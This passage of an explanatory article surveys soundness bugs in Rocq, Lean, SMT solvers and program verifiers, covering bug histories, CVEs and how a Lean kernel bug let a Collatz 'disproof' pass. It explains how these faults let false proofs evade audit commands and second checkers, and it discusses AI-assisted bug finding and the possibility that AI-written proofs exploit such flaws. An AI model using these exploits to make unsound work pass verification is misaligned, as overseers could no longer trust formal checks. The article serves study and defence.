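# Soundness bugs in proof assistants, SMT solvers and program verifiers: the record and what it means for AI oversight

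## What is a soundness bug, and which parts of a checker must be trusted?

Proof assistants, SMT solvers and program verifiers check whether a claim holds by the rules of formal logic. In a proof assistant such as Rocq (formerly Coq), Lean or Isabelle, a person or an AI system writes a proof in a formal language and the program checks it step by step. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, such as the widely used Z3 or cvc5, takes a logical formula about things like numbers, strings and arrays, and works out whether any choice of values makes it true. A program verifier such as Dafny or Verus takes software and a written specification and tries to prove that the software meets the specification on every possible input, usually by passing logical formulas to an SMT solver.

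People turn to these tools when human checking is not enough. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres. According to Adams (2016), in *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics*, the referees spent five years on it and could declare themselves only 99% certain. Hales then organised a team to write out the whole argument for proof assistants, which took about 20 person-years and ended in 2014. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives a newer reason to use these tools. AI coding agents now produce code faster than people can review it, so it is attractive to review a specification and have a machine check the code against it.

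A checking tool is sound if every claim it accepts follows from its rules, and a soundness bug is a fault that lets the tool accept a claim that does not. Mature tools have such bugs. In July 2026 Lean accepted a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers, because of an error in its checking code. Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, wrote about the episode in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic) and said that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

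### Failures of other kinds

A tool can crash, run out of time, or reject a valid proof (a completeness bug) without being unsound. These failures waste effort, but the user notices them because the proof did not go through. Philipp's system accepts a solver's answer only after a small verified program has checked the reasoning behind it. He is content for that program to reject some correct reasoning, because this reduces the system's coverage but doesn't make it unsound.

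The same bug can sometimes cause both kinds of failure. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes tests of commercial equivalence checkers, which hardware companies use to confirm that a circuit design computes the same thing as a reference program. Some of these tools wrongly rejected designs that did match. The counterexample often contained the value that the tool had miscalculated for the reference program. When the testers asked the tool to prove that the program produces this wrong value, it often did, so a bug that had seemed only to cause wrong rejections also produced false proofs.

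A checker can also correctly accept a proof of the wrong claim. The formal statement may not capture what its author meant, and Adams points out that the discrepancy may be in a definition several layers below the statement that everyone reads. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. The checker checks only whether the proof is valid. Users can also add axioms, which are assumptions accepted without proof. If an axiom is false, any proof that relies on it is worthless, even though the checker has made no error. Lean therefore tracks the axioms behind each proof so that readers can list them.

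### Why one contradiction proves everything

Logicians write False for a statement that no consistent system can prove. A proof of False is an accepted proof of a contradiction, and one such proof makes every other statement provable. Suppose a checker has accepted both a statement P and its negation, and let Q be any statement, such as 2 + 2 = 5.

1. P holds, so "P or Q" holds, because an "or" needs only one true side.
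2. The negation of P holds too, so the true side of "P or Q" cannot be P.
3. Therefore Q holds.

A contradiction can be used to prove any statement P, whatever its subject. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) derived Fermat's theorem from a contradiction about text strings. The security company's researchers had found an extreme input on which Lean's logical definition of a string-slicing function returned an empty string, while the compiled code for the same function returned the entire original string. Lean accepted both results, so it accepted that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and Fermat's Last Theorem followed without any number theory.

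Finding a proof of False does not make older theorems false, and proofs that don't use the faulty feature are unaffected. But the checker's acceptance of a proof is no longer enough to show that the theorem is true. Somebody also has to establish that the proof does not rely on the fault.

### How each tool reaches its verdict

Most of the code in a proof assistant does not decide whether a proof is accepted. The user writes a script of tactics, commands that tell the system to simplify an expression or argue by induction, and a front end fills in the details that people leave out. In Lean and Rocq, the result is a proof object, a complete record of the reasoning in the system's basic logic. A small component called the kernel checks this record and accepts or rejects it. If a faulty tactic produces an invalid proof object, the kernel rejects it. This is why The Lean Language Reference says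 that bugs in tactics do not threaten Lean's soundness.

The idea of a kernel goes back to Robin Milner, who developed the proof assistant Edinburgh LCF in the 1970s. *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel, 2019) recounts that Milner kept running out of memory for storing proofs and solved the problem with abstract types. In ML, the language of his system, a programmer can declare an abstract type, whose values the rest of the program can reach only through a fixed set of functions. Milner declared a type `thm` for theorems, with the inference rules of the logic as its only operations. ML's type checker then ensures that every value of type `thm` comes from a chain of legitimate inferences, whatever code a user writes on top, so the system can discard the proof and keep the theorem. The 1979 preface to Edinburgh LCF, quoted in *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle (25 Years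 Later)* (Paulson, 2012), states that "all values of type thm must be theorems".

Isabelle and the related HOL systems still follow this scheme. Lean and Rocq keep the proof object, which takes more memory but lets a separate program check it again. In either case, the benefit depends on a kernel small enough to get right. In the mid-2010s, Adams counted about 900 lines of code in the logical core of HOL Light and roughly 13,000 in that of Coq 8.4, which does much more work, such as establishing that recursive functions terminate. He thought very few people fully understood the Coq core. These counts are more useful for comparing the two designs than for describing today's versions.

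An SMT solver gives one of three answers about a formula. *Sat* means that some assignment of values makes the formula true, and the solver can print that assignment, called a model. *Unsat* means that no assignment does, and *unknown* means that the solver could not decide. Over the whole numbers, "x > 3 and x < 5" is sat, with the model x = 4, while "x > 3 and x < 4" is unsat. According to Philipp, the solver first rewrites the formula into a more convenient form. Then one component handles the pattern of "and", "or" and "not", while others contribute facts about arithmetic and other subjects. An error at any of these stages can change sat to unsat or the reverse.

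A program verifier turns a program and its specification into verification conditions, which are logical formulas whose truth implies that the program meets the specification. For example, suppose a function returns x + 1, and its specification requires the result to be above 0 whenever x is at least 0. The verification condition is "if x ≥ 0, then x + 1 > 0" for every x. A solver checks whether some x satisfies a formula, so the verifier negates the condition and asks the solver for an x that satisfies "x ≥ 0 and x + 1 ≤ 0". Any such x would be a counterexample. If the solver returns unsat, no counterexample exists and the verifier reports success.

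Verifying real programs takes many such queries. Philipp's 20 packages of Rust code produced 3,726. Verus, the verifier he used, translates a program through two intermediate languages into queries for Z3, and it accepts a function only if Z3 returns unsat for every query. Boogie, another widely used verifier, also performs a long series of translations, according to *Formally Validating a Practical Verification Condition Generator (extended version)* (2021).

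### Wrong unsat and wrong sat

Verifiers use solvers to search for counterexamples, so a solver's two possible errors have very different consequences. If the solver wrongly returns unsat, it has missed a counterexample, and the verifier accepts a faulty program. A wrong sat makes the verifier reject a correct program, which is less serious because the programmer sees an error message and may find on investigation that the code was fine.

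Mansur, Wüstholz and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Critical Bugs in SMT Solvers Using Blackbox Mutational Fuzzing*, call only wrong unsat answers "critical", partly for this reason and partly because they are harder to catch. A sat answer normally comes with a model, which anyone can check by substituting its values into the formula. An unsat answer comes with no such evidence unless the solver also writes out its reasoning. Checking models works in practice. *Agent-Guided Configuration Tuning for SMT Solvers* (2026) reports 6,661 runs in which a solver, under various option settings, produced a wrong model, and automatic validation kept every one of those settings from being adopted for the problem group concerned. However, a failed check does not show whether the formula is unsatisfiable or the solver printed the wrong values for a satisfiable formula.

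Test generators such as KLEE instead use solvers to find input values that would drive a program down a chosen path, then run the program on those values. A wrong unsat makes the tool treat the path as unreachable, so if the path ends in an error, the tool never generates a test for it. At worst, a wrong sat produces an input that doesn't follow the intended path, which wastes one test.

An SMT solver can wrongly return unsat even on a small formula. Philipp found that Z3, in its default configuration, returned unsat for a formula requiring a subset of {0, 1, 2, 3} that contains 0 and whose union with itself has four elements. The full set {0, 1, 2, 3} satisfies this formula. Verus never generates finite-set formulas in this form, so this bug did not affect its users, but a verifier that used such a formula to search for a counterexample would have approved a false claim.

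Researchers who test solvers often use "soundness bug" more loosely. Following earlier work, *Once4All* (2025), a testing tool, counts a formula as a soundness bug if one solver returns sat and another returns unsat, and classifies wrong models separately. Totals under this definition combine wrong unsats with wrong sats, which are less dangerous.

### The trusted base

The trusted base of a tool is all the code, hardware and assumptions that must be right for its verdict to be right. Proof assistants are designed to keep nearly everything except the kernel out of the trusted base, but the separation is weaker in practice. In *How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct?*, a discussion on the Rocq forum, one participant explains that Rocq's pretyper, the part of the front end that infers missing details, plays no role in checking a proof. In theory, it lies outside the trusted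 base. But it shares memory with the kernel, and a sufficiently strange input can make it overwrite the kernel's data, after which the verdict can't be trusted.

Lean's developers recommend a stricter procedure for high-risk proofs. A tool called comparator builds the proof inside a sandbox, exports it, and has the kernel or an independent checker replay it against a statement the user wrote beforehand. According to their manual, the user must still trust the logic itself, comparator's own code, the sandbox, and the statement, and that the checkers don't all share a bug.

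Convenience features can enlarge the trusted base. Lean lets a proof run a calculation as compiled code and adopt the result as an axiom. This is much faster than having the kernel do the calculation, but the user must then trust the compiler too. The Fermat "proof" used this feature, and when Trail of Bits asked Lean to list the axioms behind the theorem, the list included one besides the usual three.

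A verifier's trusted base is larger because it normally includes the solver and all the translation that precedes it. Philipp knew of three soundness bugs in the Verus version he used, all in code that runs before the solver. In each case, Z3 correctly returned unsat, but the formula Verus had sent it no longer matched the program. The compiler must also be trusted, because if it silently generates wrong machine code, a proof about the source text does not carry over to the program that runs.

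### Three ways to sort the bugs

A checker's rules may be wrong, or the rules may be right and the program may apply them wrongly. Philipp found examples of both involving SMT-LIB, the standard language for solver input. The code was at fault in two solvers, Boolector and an older version of Bitwuzla, which handled local definitions in a way the standard forbids and returned wrong answers as a result. In the other case, the standard's text on converting bit patterns to floating-point numbers, read literally, disagreed with Z3 on 12,867 inputs, and Philipp judged the text to be at fault. A second program written from the same rules has a good chance of exposing an error in the first one's code, but it will repeat any error in the rules.

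A soundness bug in a proof assistant can be inside or outside the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) announces a fix for one inside it. The kernel skipped a type check when handling one kind of data type, so it could accept a proof of False. The string-slicing fault was outside the kernel, and a user who refuses proofs with extra axioms is not affected by it. A proof that exploits a kernel bug may use no extra axioms, so this precaution can miss it. Most solvers and verifiers have no kernel in this sense, so it is more useful to ask whether the fault was in the solver, the translation or the compiler.

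Ordinary work can trigger some soundness bugs by accident, while others need an input built to trigger them. When Mansur and colleagues reported one Z3 bug, a developer mistook their randomly generated formula for the output of a tool from his own doctoral thesis, which suggests that normal use could have triggered the bug. A Lean bug fixed in July 2026, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), could be exploited only by a malicious metaprogram, code that runs inside the proof assistant and builds proofs, and such code already had more direct ways to cheat.

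How reassuring this is depends on who writes the proofs. Lean's manual distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, and it counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. Adams argued in 2016 that an auditor should assume bad intent even of human teams. Hales had paid a cash bounty for each of about 700 lemmas, and somebody who knew of a back door might have been tempted to use it. Adams also doubted that flaws exploited on purpose can be clearly separated from those triggered by accident. A badly written proof-search routine may produce odd variable names or clumsy string operations that no person would type, and so trigger a flaw that looked too obscure to matter.

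## How did Rocq come to accept proofs of False?

The developers of Rocq (formerly Coq) keep a public record of critical bugs in its releases since version 8.0. The edition for version 8.20.0, *critical-bugs.md*, has 56 entries. It lists 49 of the bugs as fixed, six as open and one as probably not exploitable. Not every entry is a finished proof of False. Some are memory errors that an attacker might be able to turn into one, and a few are assumptions in the standard library that turned out to contradict the logic.

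| Component | Entries | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators, which carry out calculations inside proofs | 22 | 2 |
| Module system, which packages definitions for reuse | 8 | 2 |
| Universes, the levels that keep types from containing themselves | 7 | 0 |
| Guard checker, which confirms that recursive functions terminate | 5 | 0 |
| Library axioms that clash with the logic or the code | 5 | 0 |
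| Other typing rules | 4 | 0 |
| Everything else | 5 | 2 |

These categories overlap. Most of the module bugs could also be classed as universe bugs, because the module system had lost or misread a universe constraint.

The developers also estimate how easily somebody could hit each bug by accident. They consider this unlikely for 21 entries, or say the bug needs unusual input such as a custom plugin. They think somebody could hit another 20 by accident, at least when using a particular feature. The other 15 entries have no rating.

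### Recursion that never ends

In Rocq, a proof is a program that returns evidence for a statement, so every program must finish. Otherwise, a function that called itself forever could count as a proof of any statement without ever returning evidence for it. The guard checker, which is part of the kernel, enforces termination by accepting a recursive function only if every call it makes to itself passes on a smaller piece of the original argument. For example, a natural number is either 0 or the successor of a smaller number, so a function that receives the successor of k may call itself on k.

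Suppose it wrongly accepted a function f defined by f(x) = f(x) + 1.

1. Write m for f(0). By the definition of f, m = m + 1.
2. Rocq can prove that no number equals its successor. Zero is not a successor, so 0 ≠ 1. Numbers with equal successors are themselves equal, so if k + 1 equalled k + 2, then k would equal k + 1. By induction, the equation fails for every number.
3. Rocq now has a statement and its negation, and hence a proof of False.

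Any guard checker would reject a definition this simple, but the real bugs involve functions defined inside other functions. *Rocq Prover 8.20 before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Non-Terminating Fixpoint*, an advisory from the security company VulnCheck, describes one of them, CVE-2026-72703. Suppose an outer function receives an argument n and defines several helper functions inside itself. A helper's parameter is *uniform* if the helper passes it along unchanged in every call, so a uniform parameter that starts as a smaller piece of n remains one. But the checker looked only at calls that a helper made to itself. When the helpers called only each other, it found no calls to examine and treated every parameter as uniform. A parameter could then grow as one helper called another, while the checker still counted it as smaller than n. The outer function could therefore call itself on an argument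 that was not smaller, and the result was a value equal to its own successor.

Red Hat's *CVE-2026-72705 rocq* (2026) describes a related bug that arose when a recursive function passed itself as an argument. The checker unfolded ordinary definitions that received the function to check how they used it, but it did not follow calls to other recursive functions. This let a user define a type T that was identical to its own negation. Assuming T then gives a contradiction, because "not T" holds as well, so "not T" must hold. But "not T" is T, so T holds too, and together they prove False.

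Some of the older guard bugs in the developers' list are simpler mistakes. The kernel represents each variable by a number that counts how many enclosing definitions lie between its use and its declaration. Code that moves an expression inside another definition has to adjust these numbers. The guard checker omitted one such adjustment, probably from version 5.10 until December 2008. Bruno Barras, a Coq developer, found the error. Maxime Dénès, another developer, found a similar one in 2014 in the check on functions that produce infinite data. Two more bugs in the list, in other parts of the system, were also caused by miscounted variables.

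Another bug in the guard condition concerned the logic more than the code. *Propositional extensionality* is an axiom stating that two statements are equal if each implies the other. Many mathematicians regard it as harmless, and one of Rocq's libraries had assumed it since version 6.1. It was inconsistent with the guard condition of the time, but nobody knew this until shortly before the developers tightened the condition in October 2014. VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover through 9.2.0 Guard Checker Trusts Corrupted Recursive Tree After Transport* describes a similar clash. A function rewrites its argument along an equality between types, which changes the data that the guard checker uses to decide what counts as smaller, and the checker does not examine that data again. The demonstration needs two axioms that are consistent with Rocq's logic, so VulnCheck blames the guard check rather than the axioms.

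The count of five guard bugs is therefore out of date. The Rocq Prover changelog for version 9.1.0, of September 2025, describes three more incorrect guard checks that led to inconsistencies or let unsafe calls through. The errors were in how the checker treated a function's secondary arguments, handled nested case distinctions, and simplified expressions across a recursive function. Together with the three that VulnCheck and Red Hat describe, that makes at least six since the 8.20.0 list.

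Part of the difficulty is that the guard checker has no exact specification. Christine Paulin-Mohring first implemented it in the 1990s, and several people have extended and repaired it since. Without a specification, nobody can prove the code correct, and it is not always clear whether a failure comes from the rules or from the code. Researchers have begun to write a faithful copy of the checker in Rocq itself as a step towards proving it correct.

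### Lost universe constraints

Every type in Rocq belongs to a larger type called a universe. The type of natural numbers belongs to a universe, that universe belongs to the next one up, and so on without end. Users usually write `Type` without a level, and Rocq gives each occurrence a level variable and records constraints between these variables. A collection of definitions is acceptable if some choice of levels satisfies all the constraints.

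A bug that loses a constraint works as follows.

1. One definition places universe u inside universe v, which requires u < v.
2. Another definition requires v ≤ u. On its own, this is harmless.
3. Together they require u < v ≤ u, which no levels satisfy, so Rocq should reject the combination.
4. If some component has dropped the constraint u < v, Rocq accepts both. Universe v now fits within u, which is itself a member of v, so in effect a universe is a member of itself.

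Hurkens' paradox derives a proof of False from such a universe. The idea goes back to Cantor's theorem, that every collection has more subcollections than members. If a universe contains itself, one can define a type by ranging over all types in the universe, including the one being defined. Antonius Hurkens found a short way to build a type that is, roughly speaking, too large to satisfy Cantor's theorem, which gives a contradiction.

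One feature, template polymorphism, produced four entries in the developers' list. It lets a data type such as `list` adapt its universe level to its contents, so one definition covers both lists of numbers and lists of types. Hugo Herbelin added it in May 2006. In 2011 the developers fixed a case in which two parameters shared a level. In 2014 they corrected an error in deciding how a proof may take such a data type apart. In August 2019 they repaired a more general failure to collect constraints on a parameter, and three months later Gaëtan Gilbert found that this repair had missed some. The developers rated both 2019 bugs as moderately likely to occur by chance.

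Rocq stores checked proofs in compiled files, which other proofs can then load. Another bug, in versions 8.2 to 8.4, left some constraints from the module system out of these files. Enrico Tassi discovered it in 2014 by running coqchk, a separate program that re-checks compiled files, on the Mathematical Components library. It is one of the few bugs in the list that somebody found by re-checking a large body of real mathematics, and the developers noted that a user could have exploited it by mistake.

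*CVE-2026-72714 rocq* (Vasilev, 2026), a report in the bug tracker of the Linux distribution Fedora, describes a recent fault that made Rocq stop enforcing universe constraints altogether. Rocq lets a user switch universe checking off inside a module, and the check should come back on when the module closes. The kernel keeps two copies of this setting, and Rocq restored only one. The command that displays the setting showed checking as on, while the part of the kernel that compares universes went on accepting inconsistent definitions.

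### Fast evaluators and the "falso" package

Some proofs depend on long calculations. To decide whether two expressions have the same value, Rocq can use any of three evaluators. The lazy machine works on the expressions directly. The virtual machine translates them to bytecode for a small interpreter, and the native evaluator translates them to OCaml code and compiles it. The kernel relies on the result, so a bug in either translation can make it accept a false theorem.

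In 2015, Guillaume Claret's package "falso" let anyone exploit one such bug. Claret's *A proof of false in Coq* explains that the bug was in `vm_compute`, the command that uses the virtual machine, and involved data types with very many constructors. A constructor is one of the basic forms that a value of a type can take. A type for the days of the week, for example, has seven.

1. By Rocq's rules, different constructors of a type always give different values, and a short proof establishes this for any pair.
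2. The virtual machine distinguished constructors by internal codes. With more than 256 constructors (Claret gives the limit as 255), two of them could end up with the same code.
3. The virtual machine therefore treated two different values as equal, which contradicts the proof in step 1.

Dénès and Pierre-Marie Pédrot, both Coq developers, had discovered the technique. With Claret's package installed, a user could prove any statement in one line. Rocq's `Print Assumptions` command, which lists the axioms behind a proof, listed none. The bug had been there since version 8.1 and affected every recent stable release until 8.4.6. The package soon disappeared from the main repository because of what Claret calls "a political turmoil". He thought that a maintained collection of such proofs for each version would be useful.

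In version 8.5, the native evaluator converted Rocq names to OCaml names in a way that could turn two different names into the same one, which let a user identify True with False. Another bug in the evaluator, present from 8.5 until 8.16.1, compared the wrong parts of two function types. The developers described its risk as "systematic". The virtual machine also mishandled universes from 8.5 onwards. The Coq team called this bug critical and fixed it in version 8.7.2.

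### When the bugs arrived and how long they stayed

The list gives dates or releases and a risk rating for many entries. Where the developers do not name the first repaired release, the next table gives the last affected release, preceded by "after".

| Fault | Introduced | Fixed | Developers' view of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Guard checker** | | | |
| Miscounted variable | probably 5.10 | 8.2 | improbable by chance |
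| Clash with propositional extensionality | 6.1 | October 2014 | unlikely by chance |
| Some arguments of record fields unchecked | 8.5 | after 8.5pl2 | unlikely by chance |
| **Universes** | | | |
| Two parameters sharing a level | 8.1 | 8.3pl3 | unlikely by chance |
| Template polymorphism missing constraints | 8.1, in principle | 8.10.0 | moderate |
| Further missing constraints | 8.1, in principle | 8.10.2 | moderate |
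| Global level captured by a local one | 8.5 | after 8.8 | unlikely, needs a plugin |
| Constraints lost in background proof checking | 8.5 | after 8.10 | unlikely |
| One level simplified to a lower one | 8.10.0 | after 8.10.2 | unlikely without a plugin |
| Levels misjudged inside sections | 8.12 | 8.16 | possible by accident |
| **Modules** | | | |
| Restriction on data types ignored | probably 7.4 | 8.15.1 | unlikely |
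| Constraints missing from compiled files | probably 8.2 | March 2014 | possible by mistake |
| Inlining that loses universe levels | unknown | 8.8.1 | medium |
| Built-in operations matching anything | 8.11 | 8.19.0 | high in some modules, otherwise low |
| Unsafe flags unreported after inlining | 8.6 | open | moderate, none with coqchk |
| Disabled universe check unreported | 8.11 or earlier | open | moderate, none with coqchk |
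| **Evaluators** | | | |
| Invalid optimisation in the lazy machine | before 7.0 | May 2008 | unrealistic by chance |
| Overflow on very large records | 8.1 | open | needs enormous definitions |
| Memory corruption from ill-typed terms | 8.1 | open | a crash, barring a deliberate attack |
| Overflow on large unevaluated expressions | 8.1 | 8.13.0 | medium |
| Cached values open to change by tactics | 8.1 | 8.17.0 | needs an unusual construction |
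| Wrong parts of function types compared | 8.5 | 8.16.1 | systematic |
| Infinite data expanded in the wrong context | 8.9 | 8.16.1 | low |
| Wrong multiplication on 32-bit machines | 8.10.0 | after 8.10.2 | critical on those machines |
| Wrong division for large shifts | 8.10 | after 8.19 | possible by chance |
| Overflow in floating-point operations | 8.13.0 | 8.13.1 | high for users of the feature |
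| Faulty update of built-in arrays | 8.13.0 | 8.13.2 | systematic for users of the feature |
| Faulty arrays of floating-point numbers | 8.13.0 | 8.14.1 | critical in some combinations |
| Altered arrays compared as if unaltered | 8.13 | 8.16.1 | some for users of the feature |
| **Axioms and other** | | | |
| Wrong axiom on comparing floating-point numbers | 8.11.0 | after 8.11.2 | proof of False if used |
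| Wrong classification of floating-point numbers | 8.11.0 | after 8.15.1 | proof of False with library axioms |
| Functions read back as floating-point numbers | 8.11.0 | 8.18.0 | proof of False with native evaluation |
| Side effects mishandled in definitions | 8.6 or earlier | 8.12.1 | unlikely by mistake |
| Unsafe flags in sections unreported | 8.11 | 8.14 | low |
| Compiled files insufficiently checked | 8.10 | 8.19 | only with crafted files |
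| Wrong marks on irrelevant proofs | 8.19.0 | 8.19.1 | low |

Many of these bugs came with new features. Version 8.13 alone introduced four involving built-in arrays or floating-point operations, and the developers fixed three of them within the next few releases. Bugs that need an odd combination of features lasted much longer, and these were the ones the developers tended to rate as unlikely.

When bugs were found depended heavily on who was looking. Gilbert, who has worked on the kernel for years, found 13 of the 56 bugs, alone or with a colleague. The count therefore reflects the attention of a few experts as well as the quality of the code, and a component with few entries may only have had fewer close readers.

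### Stérin's search in March 2026

In 2026 an AI model was also used in the search. Tristan Stérin and Yannick Forster had already tried Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary proofs. In February, Stérin (2026) reported in *Opus 4.6 is great at formal proofs (Rocq/Lean4)* that the model had proved 258 of the 260 lemmas in a Rocq proof about the busy beaver problem, which asks how long a program of a given size can run before it stops. The model had no human input beyond the prompt, and 70% of its proofs were shorter than the originals. It also completed an 18-page university assignment on proof assistants.

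In March Stérin reused the set-up to look for proofs of False, this time with hints from experts, and found seven in Rocq after about 72 hours of computing. That is a large number even with help, since human experts had been finding at most roughly a handful of entries a year. The hints make it hard to say how much the model could have achieved alone, because knowing which part of a kernel is fragile is a large share of the work. VulnCheck credits Stérin and Jonathan Brossard jointly with CVE-2026-72703, the bug with helper functions that call each other. The developers fixed it in version 9.2.0, released in March 2026.

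### The CVE entries of August 2026 and coqchk

CVE is a public catalogue that gives each known security vulnerability a number. At least five Rocq bugs were added to it on 24 August 2026. Several had been public for months or years, and the entries mainly brought them to the attention of people who manage software security. VulnCheck scored each one at 6.8 out of 10, or medium severity, on the assumption that an attacker needs local access and some action by a user. That assumption is reasonable for ordinary software but fits a proof assistant less well, because somebody who downloads a proof and checks it has already supplied both. NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, had not added its own assessment of CVE-2026-72703.

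| Entry | What the check missed | Affected versions | Repair | coqchk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-72703 | Calls between helper functions | 8.20 until 9.2.0 | 9.2.0 | no verdict given |
| CVE-2026-72704 | Changed recursion data after a rewrite | up to 9.2.0 | proposed, not merged in August | no verdict given |
| CVE-2026-72705 | A recursive function passed as an argument | before 9.2.0 | 9.2.0 | no verdict given |
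| CVE-2026-72714 | Universe check left off after a module closes | up to 9.2.0 | Fedora lists 9.3.0 | no verdict given |
| CVE-2020-37268 | Unsafe step missing from the list of assumptions | up to 9.2.0 | open in August | rejects the file |

CVE-2026-72714 had no fix in August. Vasilev's report was closed on 6 October, when Fedora released packages of Rocq 9.3.0, so Fedora users can now update.

The last entry in the table concerns the audit command, `Print Assumptions`, which should reveal both axioms and any use of switched-off checks. VulnCheck's *Coq and Rocq Prover Print Assumptions Omits Unsafe Universe Checking* explains how one such use goes unreported. Somebody turns off universe checking in a module, proves False there, and exposes the result through a parameter that Rocq inlines, copying the body of the definition into the place where another module uses it. The copy loses the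 record that universe checking was off, so `Print Assumptions` reports that the final theorem depends on nothing. Jason Gross found this gap, and the developers have known of it since at least the 8.20.0 list. They rate the risk as moderate for people who do not run coqchk and zero for people who do, because coqchk rejects the compiled file.

The other four advisories do not mention coqchk, so they don't show whether it would have caught the guard bugs or the universe bug. Three of the four, all except CVE-2026-72704, describe bugs that allow a proof of False for which `Print Assumptions` reports no assumptions, so a user who relied on that command alone would have had no warning.

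Of the 56 entries in the developers' list, 28 did not affect coqchk, 11 did, and for 17 the developers do not know or do not say clearly. Twenty of the 28 were evaluator bugs, which coqchk escapes mostly because it contains neither the virtual machine nor the native evaluator. It repeats the calculation with simpler, slower code. It has done worse on bugs in the rules of the logic. It accepted the template polymorphism exploits in the versions that the developers tested, and it shared the bug that let built-in operations match anything in a module. It also had a fault of its own from version 8.10, when it stopped properly checking the data in the compiled files it loads, so a specially made file could crash it or make it run arbitrary code. Mario Carneiro's report led to a repair in 2023, which was released in 8.19.

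## How did Lean come to accept a disproof of the Collatz conjecture?

Lean is younger than Rocq. Leonardo de Moura started it in 2013, and Lean 4, the current version, was officially released in September 2023. The Lean FRO (Focused Research Organization), a non-profit he co-founded that year, develops it. By the summer of 2026, AI companies were using Lean to back up their mathematical claims. Lean FRO's *About* records that in August OpenAI released Lean certificates with an announcement about ten research problems, and Anthropic released Lean proofs of new results on the Riemann zeta function. Weeks before these releases, Lean's kernel had publicly accepted a false theorem.

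### The disproof and the fix

The Collatz conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean disproof, written with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, the word Lean users write in place of a missing proof, so it looked complete. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker.

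De Moura wrote a postmortem of the episode, and skybrian posted long extracts from it on the discussion site Tildes under the title *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of False and reported it. The reduction removed everything about Collatz, leaving the developers with a short test of the bug itself. They pushed a fix an hour after the report. Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO reviewed it and suggested improvements, and release 4.32.2 came out the same day.

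Kumar does not seem to have expected anybody to believe the result for long. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a September 2026 LessWrong post by formal-methods practitioners Max and Thomas, says that Kumar used the bug "cheekily" to launch his company. The company uses Candle, a formally verified proof checker that he co-wrote. According to Max, everyone who reviewed the disproof, including Anthropic's model Claude, could find the trick.

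Thomas, who writes Lean metaprograms for a living, adds that writing the faulty definition out as ordinary source code made Lean report an error before the definition reached the kernel. Clicking on it in Lean's editor display also caused an error. He suggests automating the first test by converting every definition in a suspect proof back to source code and inspecting those that fail.

### The argument that nobody checked

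The fault was in how the kernel handled nested inductive types. An inductive type is a data type defined by its constructors. It is *nested* if its definition uses the type inside another inductive type, as when a tree is defined as a node holding a list of smaller trees. The kernel's rules for inductive types do not cover this case directly, so the kernel rewrites the definition first.

1. It makes a private copy of the list type, specialised to trees. A value of the copy is either empty or a tree followed by another value of the copy.
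2. It replaces "list of trees" by this copy, so the tree type and the copy stand side by side with no nesting.
3. It checks the pair by the ordinary rules.
4. It translates the result back into the form that the user wrote and stores it.

The list type has one parameter, the type of its elements, which appears in the copy because it appears in the fields of the list's constructors. A *phantom* parameter does not appear in any constructor field. Suppose a type called Labelled has two parameters, a type A and a number n, and its only constructor stores a value of type A. Then n is a phantom parameter. If a tree definition uses "Labelled tree 3", the copy made in step 1 stores a tree but does not contain the 3.

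If the definition has a piece of text where the 3 should be, the kernel should reject it, because n must be a number. But in step 3 it checked only the copy, which no longer contained the text, and in step 4 it stored the original, including the mistake. Later checks rely on stored definitions having correct types, so somebody could use the mistake to derive False. The fix makes the kernel check the types of these arguments too.

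Ordinary Lean code could not trigger this bug, because the front end checks the same arguments and rejects the mistake. Only a metaprogram that sends a definition straight to the kernel avoids that check. Even so, The Lean Language Reference warned that the bug also defeated comparator. The sandbox did not help, because the exported proof included the faulty definition and the kernel accepted it again when rechecking the proof.

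De Moura classed the fault as an implementation bug, not a hole in Lean's theory. That is fair for this missing check, since nobody would defend a rule that lets text stand for a number. But Thomas points out that nobody has written down all of Lean's type theory, so in places the rules are whatever the kernel accepts. He names nested inductive types as one of the last parts still to be formalised in lean4lean, a project to build a verified Lean checker. Lean4lean also had the Collatz bug, because its developers had ported the handling of inductive types from the official kernel.

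### How the same proof passed nanoda

Paulson wrote in Machine Logic that nanoda had "somehow" missed the error as well. Chris Bailey wrote nanoda separately in Rust, and it did check the argument that the official kernel skipped, but it accepted this particular argument because of an unrelated bug.

The bug was in how nanoda handled projections, expressions that take one field out of a structured value, such as the first coordinate of a point. In Lean's proof format, a projection records the name of the structure, the number of the field and the value. Nanoda did not check the name, so a projection labelled with the wrong structure could pass. The official kernel never examined one position, and Kumar's proof put an expression there that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. Lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel, so all three checkers would probably have accepted the disproof if nanoda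 was a week out of date.

Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda had a fix a week before Gopinathan's report. It was strange that two unrelated bugs surfaced so close together and then appeared in one proof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he cannot rule out that the AI model he used had seen the nanoda report. Breitner suggested instead that models had recently become strong enough to find such bugs, so several people were finding them at about the same time.

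These explanations are compatible. Breitner's fits other events around that time. Stérin had used a model to find seven proofs of False in Rocq in March, and models helped find four more Lean kernel bugs between July and August. His explanation accounts for why old bugs were found around the same time, but not for why the proof matched the bug in nanoda so exactly. The model could have read Chen's report, or it could have tested its attempts against both checkers. The extracts from the postmortem don't settle the question.

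De Moura concluded that checking with a second kernel still works if users keep both kernels up to date, because the false proof needed two distinct bugs in two programs. His argument is reasonable for this case, but a bug that became known in August did not need a second bug in another program.

### Other kernel bugs of July and August

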